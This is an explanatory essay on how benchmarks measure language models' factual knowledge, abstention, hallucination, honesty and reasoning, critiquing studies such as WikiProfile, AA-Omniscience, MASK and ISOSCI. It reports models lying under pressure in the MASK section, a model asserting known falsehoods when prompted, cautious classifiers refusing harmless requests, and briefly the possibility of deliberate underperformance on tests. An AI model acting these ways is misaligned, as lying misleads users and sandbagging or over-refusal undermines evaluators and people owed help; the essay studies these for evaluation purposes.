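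### Encoded facts that a model does not recall

Calderon and colleagues measure encoding without looking inside the model, so they can test commercial systems. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. A model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of its answers are right, not counting those the judge can't mark as right or wrong.

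Two of the ten items test encoding by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and asks the model to continue. For example, an article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. The other item gives the same text followed by a question. A model that passes either item counts as having encoded the fact.

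Four items test what Calderon and colleagues call knowledge, a demanding standard of recall. Two wordings ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, all without the passage, and the model has to pass all four. It answers them once with chain-of-thought ("thinking") and once without. The encoding tests never allow thinking, because with it the model might work out a fact it had not stored. The remaining four items are multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

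The results put each fact into one of five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking. Direct recall requires no thinking, and recall with thinking does. Inference without encoding covers facts that the model fails to reproduce from the passage but gets right by thinking. These are the shares for five of the 13 models:

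| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

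The strongest models in the study encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had not recalled directly, but fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

In the models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one correct answer in eight and the number with nearly all eight correct. If thinking just made the answers more varied, the first number would have risen but the second would have fallen. Consistency did fall in most of the Gemma 3 models, which wrote out steps only because the prompt told them to. The models may also have inferred some answers from related facts. A model that knows Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club could make a good guess. Calderon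 and colleagues think this is less likely to be the main cause, because none of their questions requires several steps of reasoning.

### How much of the gap comes from the passing rule?

Encoding requires success on at least one of two items, and knowledge requires success on all four. If the items were independent, a model with a 0.9 chance of passing each one would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66%. These figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%, but this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall, because it does equally well with and without the passage.

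Real items are not independent. A model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another, so the rule creates a smaller gap than the 33 points in this example. If the errors overlapped completely, both figures would be 90%. Calderon and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the overlap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It would pass all four for about 61% if failures in the two directions were independent, and for 74% if they overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure is about 65%, so the failures overlap only a little, and requiring a pass in both directions lowers the result considerably. Even without that requirement, GPT-5 missed 17% of encoded facts on the direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tests.

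The paper's robustness tests do not remove this problem. At a pass mark of 0.99, the strongest models still encode nearly all facts, so lucky passes can't explain that result. But at every pass mark, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding item, and as known only if it passes all four knowledge items. Calderon and colleagues also ran 104 comparisons between closer and more natural wordings and found no significant difference, but these compared only overall success rates. A model could fail on a different 10% of facts with each wording, so requiring it to pass both could lower its success rate to 80%. A cleaner test of recall would compare answers to the same question with and without the passage, using one item for each condition.

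The rule also affects what the benchmark shows about rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. A hypothetical model has a 0.95 chance of passing any item about a popular fact and a 0.85 chance of passing any item about a rare one. If the items are independent, it encodes 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but it knows only 81% and 52%. The same 10-point difference on every item therefore produces a 2-point gap in encoding and a 29-point gap in recall.

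Calderon and colleagues also say that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose with size, from about 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the largest.

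The evidence on thinking is stronger because the models answered the same four questions with and without it. The finding that models encode nearly all facts applies only to Wikipedia, whose facts are relatively prominent and which developers probably include in training data.

### Questions that run backwards

Researchers call the Oasis problem the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when given B. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. Looking only at encoded facts could exaggerate this difference, since the encoding tests have the same answers as the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all facts, and reverse questions were still harder.

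When the models could instead choose from four options, nine did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions and had trouble only with recalling it.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A question that asks which band Bobby Paterson formed and lists Love and Money as an option gives the model the name from which it can recall Paterson. The model can check each band in the familiar direction, from band to member, without needing a link from Paterson to the band. The result does show that the fact is in the parameters, so the original error was a recall failure, but it doesn't show whether the model has a usable link in the reverse direction. Thinking could help whether or not the model has that link, since it can write down candidate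 bands and check them. With thinking, the difference between direct and reverse questions for GPT-5 shrank from 9 points to 2.

### Asking for everything a model knows

All these tests depend on somebody choosing the questions, and a model may know many things that nobody thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead give the model a subject, such as a person or place, and ask for every fact it knows about that subject. Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 subjects, each with a reference collection of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A model judge measures precision, the share of the model's statements that the collection supports, and coverage, the share of facts in the collection that the model states. Giordano and Razniewski call coverage "recall", but they don't mean the retrieval of an encoded fact.

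Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage of the 20 models, at 34.9% of the reference facts, with a precision of 39.3%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 82.7%, but covered only 8.9%. This low coverage doesn't necessarily conflict with the 95–98% encoding in WikiProfile, because a model that leaves out a fact may still know it. The BeQu prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for more facts per subject, its coverage rose from 20.7% to 27.4%.

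Higher reasoning effort also raised Claude Opus 4.6's coverage, from 17.2% at low effort to 30.6% at high effort, but its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for only 15 at high effort. Giordano and Razniewski think the extra effort mainly lowered the model's threshold for stating things, so the gain in coverage apparently didn't come just from better access to facts. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, effort made little difference to a combined measure of precision and coverage.

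A model can give a longer answer without knowing more. When asked about 100 invented subjects, including the "Valdora Strait", Llama 4 Scout offered supposed facts about 91. Precision, the share of a model's statements that are supported, can also understate its accuracy, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the documents used to check it don't contain it. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web documents contain only 41% of the information in 200. They say they measure a model's "stated knowledge", which depends on how readily the model makes statements as well as on what it has encoded.

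### Different diagnoses, different remedies

If a model has not encoded a fact, the developer can add relevant text to pre-training or build a larger model. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that size helps a great deal. If the model has encoded the fact but doesn't recall it, Calderon and colleagues recommend thinking and better post-training. They also mention adding question-and-answer pairs to pre-training. Pre-training may therefore help with either problem, but the new text would need to add facts in the first case and give practice in recalling them in the second.

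Hidden knowledge, in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, calls for a different remedy, which depends on whether the model ever produces the right answer. If it does so occasionally, a developer can sample many answers and use a classifier to choose among them. If the right answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, the developer has to change how the model generates answers, because a better way of choosing won't help. To raise a low score on BeQu, a developer may only need a prompt that asks for more, provided that precision doesn't fall too far.

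A user who wants to know which band first played at the Boardwalk can give the model a search tool in any of these cases, but a developer deciding what to train on needs to know which case applies. If the model names Oasis when given the article but not when given only the question, training on another copy of the article will probably help less than training on examples that name the club and ask for the band.

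## What do refusals, guesses and false statements reveal about knowledge?

A model that doesn't know which band first played at the Boardwalk can reply "I don't know" or name a band anyway. Which it does depends on its disposition, and the scoring rule determines how that disposition affects its score. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 50 of 100 questions. The first guesses at the remaining 50 and gets 10 right, while the second replies "I don't know" to all of them.

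| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Abstainer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The model that guesses leads by 10 points on accuracy but trails by 30 when scoring deducts a point for each error. Neither gap reflects a difference in knowledge, which covers the same 50 answers in both models.

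### Three grades instead of two

The table separates wrong answers from missing ones, which a plain accuracy score counts together. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes this kind of grading for a benchmark of short factual questions. A model judge compares each answer with the reference and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade for partly correct answers. When the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the answer counts as not attempted.

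Three-way grading shows how often a model answers wrongly, but it doesn't show which correct answers were lucky guesses. Repeating the question can help, since a guess is more likely to change than an answer the model knows. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put each question to a model seven times and sorted the results by correctness and consistency. Among the seven older models they tested, the more accurate ones tended to repeat the same wrong answer more often. Consistency is therefore some evidence against guessing, but it doesn't show that an answer is right.

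### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real case similar to the worked example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With one point deducted per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

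*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, which helps to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and an abstention scores nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper mark answers only right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

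"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' false statements to pre-training. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but accuracy scoring would penalise it for abstaining.

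Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which holds exactly when } p > t.$$

The guesser in the example is right on 20% of its guesses, so guessing raises its score only if the penalty for an error is less than a quarter of a point. A penalty of one point corresponds to a target of 50%. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the target because a model can then adjust to it, whereas an unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to have the right level of caution.

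The argument proves which strategy maximises a test-taker's score, but not that benchmarks made models guess. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Its two models also abstain at very different rates, although developers face much the same accuracy leaderboards with each new model. Even if the incentive is real, it may explain only part of the behaviour.

Some false answers also have little to do with guessing about unknown facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description. In one example, a model asked to choose a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, from Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, may pick Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates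 ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A penalty for errors would do little to prevent these mistakes if the model gives the wrong name a high probability.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out other ways to express uncertainty. "Sometime in autumn" may be true and useful when the model can't give the exact date. Stating a confidence target in the prompt also adds a task demand, because the model has to judge its own chance of being right and compare it with the target.

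### How the ranking changes

AA-Omniscience puts 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering to models without tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. With *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unattempted answers, the benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

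The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of all questions falsely. The most accurate model has repeatedly failed to get the highest net score, as results from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from April 2026 and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from autumn 2026 show:

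| Date | Highest accuracy | Net score of that model | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | about −10 and 0 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
| Autumn 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | 46 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Fable 5.1's figures imply that it answered 22% of questions falsely. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% falsely. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank first if the penalty for a false answer were less than roughly half a point. Users might reasonably prefer Fable if they check every answer and Carbon if they rely on the answers unchecked.

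The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5.1 knows more. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, and Carbon may have declined questions that it would have got right. Anthropic reported a similar difference between two of its models in a September 2026 system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. A tester could ask the model that abstained more for its best guess on the questions it skipped. Since these questions ask for exact names, dates and numbers, many correct guesses would suggest that it had known answers it didn't give.

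A low hallucination rate is also a poor measure of knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at the launch.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

A model can also leave a question unanswered because of a safety rule. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, comes with software that blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which sent the questions that Fable 5 refused to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this arrangement scored 93.18%, but the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's overall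 index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who read only the index would have missed how much refusals affected the GPQA Diamond score.

Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge. The higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the lower one counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The 37.6-point gap between them is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after Fable 5 refused them. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the test, and at least 89% of the answers it gave were correct. That figure may not reflect its knowledge of science as a whole, because the refused questions are probably concentrated in the subjects that the safeguards cover.

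The refusals may not come from the model itself. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that separate classifiers screen requests, that it had deliberately made them cautious, and that harmless requests sometimes trigger them. The refusal rate can also change with the harness, even when the knowledge in the model's parameters stays the same. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the later Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark with a harness called Pi, but 16.8% with Claude Code.

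On tests of dangerous knowledge, counting refusals as failures makes a model look safer. A model that refuses to explain a hazardous procedure appears not to know it, but someone who got past the safeguard might still obtain the procedure. A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge, even when it has answered every question.

### When is a false statement a lie?

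Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it as true. A test that compares statements only with the facts can't detect this. Take the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, and suppose that a model intends its listener to believe whatever figure it gives:

| The model believes | The model states | Compared with the facts | Compared with its belief |
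|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | True | Honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | False | Lie |
| 15% | 15% | False | Honest |
| 15% | 11.4% | True | Lie |

If the correct figure is 11.4%, a fact-checking test would fail a model that believes the figure is 15% and says so, but pass one that believes it is 15% and answers 11.4%. The test would also give a higher score to a model that knew more but was no more honest. Ren and colleagues object that developers often present results from such tests as evidence of honesty.

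MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. The tester also asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. A model judge extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief inferred from the neutral answers. Inconsistent neutral answers count as "no belief", and neither these cases nor evasive replies count as lies. On 150 examples that the researchers checked by hand, the automated result matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

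Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from 2025 or earlier. Among ten prominent ones, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used for training. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60, so models trained with more computing power tended to lie more.

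Part of the decline in honesty may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of all examples on which the model did not lie, including examples where it had no consistent belief. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of examples and a large one on 90%, and both lie on 40% of those. Their honesty scores would be 80% and 64%, although they lie equally often when they have a belief. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples with a belief would remove this effect, and Ren and colleagues do so in a separate analysis of how much models value honesty.

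### Does a neutral question reveal a belief?

Ren and colleagues treat a belief as the answer that a model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to deceive. They don't claim that models believe things as people do. To check the benchmark's labels, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it had replied to a pressure prompt and asked whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. This supports the labels only partly, because a model can recognise an error afterwards that it missed when making it.

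The pressure prompt also differs from the neutral question in ways other than its incentive to lie. It is usually a longer task with a role to play, so a false statement could be a recall failure caused by the change of wording. One could check this by keeping the role and the task but removing the reason to lie. If the model still gave the false answer, pressure would not be the explanation.

Some of MASK's prompts don't require the model to recall the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of the six categories, the system prompt supplies the true facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. These examples need no neutral questions, and ignorance is a much less likely explanation for a false statement.

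Intent is still uncertain, because MASK builds intent into its scenarios and does not check for it in each reply. A model that writes a misleading press statement may be trying to deceive the public, or it may be following instructions with no aim of its own. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. The same model could therefore look more honest on a test whose falsehoods were more harmful.

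## Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning or recall?

Many of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models' reasoning also require factual knowledge. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution to a chemistry problem in which 49 grams of potassium chlorate breaks down and gives off oxygen. To find the amount of oxygen, a model has to know the compound's formula, the weights of its atoms and the balanced equation, in which two units of potassium chlorate yield three of oxygen. It then has to convert 49 grams into 0.4 moles (a chemist's unit of amount) and multiply by three halves to get 0.6 moles of oxygen. Later in the problem, it has to recognise a metal as aluminium from two of its properties.

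The graduate-level questions in GPQA require both factual knowledge and reasoning steps in much the same way. A model that scores higher than its predecessor may have better recall, better reasoning or both. Other questions in so-called reasoning tests need hardly any steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never met the term usually can't work it out.

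### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by giving models the facts. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through each question and then extract "knowledge ingredients" from its written reasoning. These are general facts, such as the number of cups in a gallon. The researchers shuffled them, put them before the question and gave the prompt to a weaker model. If missing facts were the obstacle, the weaker model's score should rise, and its remaining errors should come from its reasoning.

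The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues call them base models, although their developers had already trained both to follow instructions. The researchers also made reasoning-tuned versions by training each model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, science problems or both. These are the GPQA scores before tuning and after tuning on both kinds of problem:

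| Model | With ingredients from its own reasoning | With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, tuned | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama, untuned | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, tuned | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's ingredients gave the untuned models a relative improvement of at least 20% and put them at least 10% ahead, also in relative terms, of the reasoning-tuned models that worked without ingredients. On GPQA, Qwen rose from 35.3% with no ingredients to 47.2%, which is a third more but only 12 points, and it led the best tuned version by less than 6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the relevant facts is a critical bottleneck.

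The same table contains evidence that reasoning matters too. With the facts supplied, the gap between tuned and untuned models grew from 6.6 to 7.3 points for Qwen and from 10.4 to 11.2 for Llama. If training on worked solutions helped mainly with recall, much of the gap should have closed. The training therefore seems to have improved something besides access to these facts, perhaps the ability to use them. However, the lists may leave out facts that only the tuned models can recall, which would weaken this argument.

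Li and colleagues also found signs that reasoning training helps recall. They gave the untuned Qwen model ingredients from the Qwen model tuned only on mathematics. On science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the untuned model scored 63.7% with these ingredients, compared with 59.0% with ingredients from its own reasoning. Yet it knew these facts about as well as the tuned model, scoring 82.5% on multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 81.5% for the tuned model. The mathematics training had apparently made the model better at bringing up relevant facts, much as thinking did in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

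### Do the ingredients give away the answer?

These results depend on the ingredients being facts and not parts of the solution. Li and colleagues read the ingredients from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that referred to the answer options or revealed any part of the answer. But one of their examples is hard to reconcile with that finding. The GPQA question describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures is not involved. One ingredient from Qwen's reasoning is that the process "does not involve R-loops", and R-loops are one of the four options.

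DeepSeek-R1's ingredients for the same question are less direct. One is that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of gene splicing, and another is that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to skipping a section. Although both statements are general in form, together they rule out two of the four answer options, R-loops and the polyA tail. A model could choose between the remaining two without understanding the therapy.

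In one of two other checks, Li and colleagues gave Qwen the ingredients from its own reasoning. Its GPQA score barely changed, which they take as a sign that the ingredients don't contain answers. But the score could stay the same even if they did, because a model gains little from conclusions it would reach anyway. The check can show that the extraction step adds nothing, but not whether the ingredients taken from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning include its conclusions.

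For the other check, Li and colleagues mixed in ingredients from five more questions on the same subject. Untuned Qwen scored 64.9% on the MMLU-Pro questions with the mixture, compared with 68.9% with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients alone and 59.0% with its own. The researchers argue that mixing would have removed any hints about a particular question. However, the original ingredients were still in the prompt, along with any hints they contained. A stricter test would take the ingredients from DeepSeek-R1's work on a different question that needs the same facts. Without such a test, the 12-point gain on GPQA probably overstates how much missing facts lowered the model's score.

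### Sorting the questions

Other researchers leave the questions unchanged and sort them by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a classifier that Thapa and colleagues trained to sort biomedical questions this way. The classifier labeled only 32.8% of the questions as needing multi-step reasoning, and models consistently did worse on those.

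Models that reason well can still show that gap. Suppose a model recalls a given fact 80% of the time and combines facts correctly 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, it will correctly answer 80% of questions that ask for a single fact, but only 46% of questions that combine three facts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). Most of the drop comes from recall, because questions with more steps usually require more facts.

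From 15,567 science questions, Li and colleagues kept the 1,260 that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with a low reasoning setting and right with a high one. Moving from low to high effort raised GPT-5's score by 3.0 points on the full set and by 12.2 points on the selected questions. The researchers examined 80 of the low-effort failures and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning. But longer reasoning can also help a model recall a fact it missed at first, so success at high effort doesn't prove that the low-effort failure came from a missing reasoning step.

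The effects of training suggest that the selection still mixes reasoning and recall. About 93% of the selected questions contain numbers that call for calculation, and on these Qwen improved more after training on mathematics than after training on science. On the 88 questions without such numbers, it answered 11 correctly before training, 12 after the mathematics training and 21 after the science training. The sample is small, and the science solutions taught how to work through problems as well as facts. Even so, if these questions tested only reasoning, the mathematics training would probably have helped more than it did.

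In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated knowledge and reasoning as the ends of a continuum and assigned each of 24 benchmarks as a whole to one side or the other, according to its design. They then looked for matching differences inside the models. One measure, the share of values close to zero in a model's early layers, did not separate the two groups. The ranking of benchmarks on this measure also changed considerably when the researchers ended every prompt with the same word.

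A classifier that read a model's internal state just before the model began to answer could often identify the right option on the knowledge benchmarks SciQ and BioMixQA. In two of the three models, it did little better on LogiQA and MathQA, which test logic and mathematics, than always choosing the most common letter. This fits the idea that a recalled answer is available at once, while a model has to work towards a derived one. The third model, Qwen2.5, fits less well, because the classifier beat the most common letter by almost as much on LogiQA (18 points) as on BioMixQA (22 points). Difficulty could also explain part of the contrast, because the right option should be easier to detect on questions that the model finds easy.

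Wang and colleagues' categories help predict whether models score higher when they write out their steps. When 16 models were asked to do this, 14 had higher average scores on reasoning benchmarks, but only nine did on knowledge benchmarks.

### Matching the questions

Abdaljalil and colleagues built ISOSCI from 144 pairs of science questions that should require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first question asks for the pressure of 2 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres, and the second asks for the acidity of a weak acid. Both require the model to recall a formula, put in the values and compute the result, but knowing the gas law doesn't help with the acid question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner questions, and a panel of three models, including Claude, decided which pairs to accept.

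Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to explain why reasoning models do better on some questions. They compared five reasoning configurations with five standard ones. In two cases, these were the same model with a reasoning setting switched on or off. A question counts as a gain if the reasoning configuration gets it right and the standard one gets it wrong. The researchers argue that better reasoning should produce gains on both questions in a pair, because the steps are the same. They call a gain on only one question knowledge-dependent, and measure how common such gains are:

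$$p_{\text{know}} = \frac{k_s + k_t}{k_s + k_t + k_b}$$

Here *k*<sub>s</sub> is the number of pairs with a gain on only the first question, *k*<sub>t</sub> the number with a gain on only the second, and *k*<sub>b</sub> the number with gains on both. Across all five comparisons, these counts were 41, 22 and 6, so 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain (91.3%) had a gain on only one question. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that, on short science problems, extended reasoning works mainly by retrieving facts more thoroughly.

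### What chance would produce

A ratio this high would appear even if the gains were random. Suppose the reasoning configuration has the same small chance *g* of a gain on every question, and that the two questions in a pair are independent. The expected share of one-sided gains is then

$$\frac{2g(1-g)}{2g(1-g)+g^2} = \frac{2(1-g)}{2-g}.$$

The five comparisons covered 720 pairs, or 1,440 questions, and produced 75 gains on individual questions. That makes *g* about 5.2%, so the formula gives a ratio of 97%. The ratio is high mainly because gains were rare, and rare gains seldom occur on both questions in a pair. If the reasoning configurations had gained on half of all questions, chance would have produced a ratio of 67%.

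Abdaljalil and colleagues do not calculate this baseline. They describe the lowest ratio, 77.8% for the model QwQ-32B, as well above chance, but chance alone would give about 96% for that comparison. The reported ratios therefore don't show that the gains depended on knowledge. If anything, the counts suggest the opposite, because six pairs had gains on both questions across the five comparisons, and chance would produce about 2.3. Shared steps could explain the excess, but so could the paired questions' identical format and similar difficulty. One could check by pairing the same questions at random and recounting the joint gains.

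The metric also counts some improvements in reasoning as knowledge. A model can't gain on a question it already answers correctly. Suppose that without extended reasoning it solves the gas problem but gets the logarithm wrong in the acid problem, and extended reasoning corrects the error. The pair then counts as knowledge-dependent, even though the model could already recall both formulas. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is an upper bound for reasons like this.

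The two comparisons that used the same model throughout showed hardly any improvement. With its reasoning setting on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 questions and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. Gains and losses this close suggest ordinary variation between runs. The models also reasoned with the setting off, because the prompt told them to think step by step in both conditions. In a sample of 20 pairs of replies, the final responses were about the same length.

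Some of the question pairs don't match properly. In one printed example, the first question gives the diameters of a pipe at two points and asks how fast liquid flows at the second. Its partner asks about gas passing through a membrane and gives the areas directly, so only the first question requires squaring the diameters. Another pair is labelled physics and chemistry, but both questions ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a range. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, although the correct answer to the second is about 0.88, so the scoring program would mark a correct reply to it wrong.

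Unreadable replies also affected the scores. Qwen3-32B gave no usable answer to 88 of the 288 questions with reasoning on and 86 with it off, sometimes because it ran out of room. These replies seem to have counted as errors, since its accuracy rises from 37% to 54% without them. The scores for o3-mini are also suspiciously low. Abdaljalil and colleagues report 60.0% for it on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, while Li and colleagues measured at least 82% on science questions from the harder MMLU-Pro. The prompts, limits or answer extraction may have lowered its scores, which casts doubt on the finding that o3-mini trails GPT-4o-mini by 24.7 points on ISOSCI. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results would be weak evidence about current systems even if the metric worked.

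### Questions that need no specialist facts

A simpler way to test reasoning is to put everything the model needs into the question. In the ant puzzle used to test internal classifiers, the prompt contains every move and the model only has to follow them. The model did worse on long paths than on short ones, and missing facts about the world can't explain that drop. Bean and colleagues use puzzles in extinct languages and languages with few written texts, which makes it less likely that a model has already learned the vocabulary. Li and colleagues object that such tests are often artificial and cover a narrow range of subjects.

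ARC-AGI-3 also withholds the rules, so a model has to discover by trial how each environment works. People can solve every environment, so specialist knowledge can't be essential. But although the task needs few facts, GPT-6 Astra's score can't measure the model's reasoning alone, because it rose so much with a different harness.

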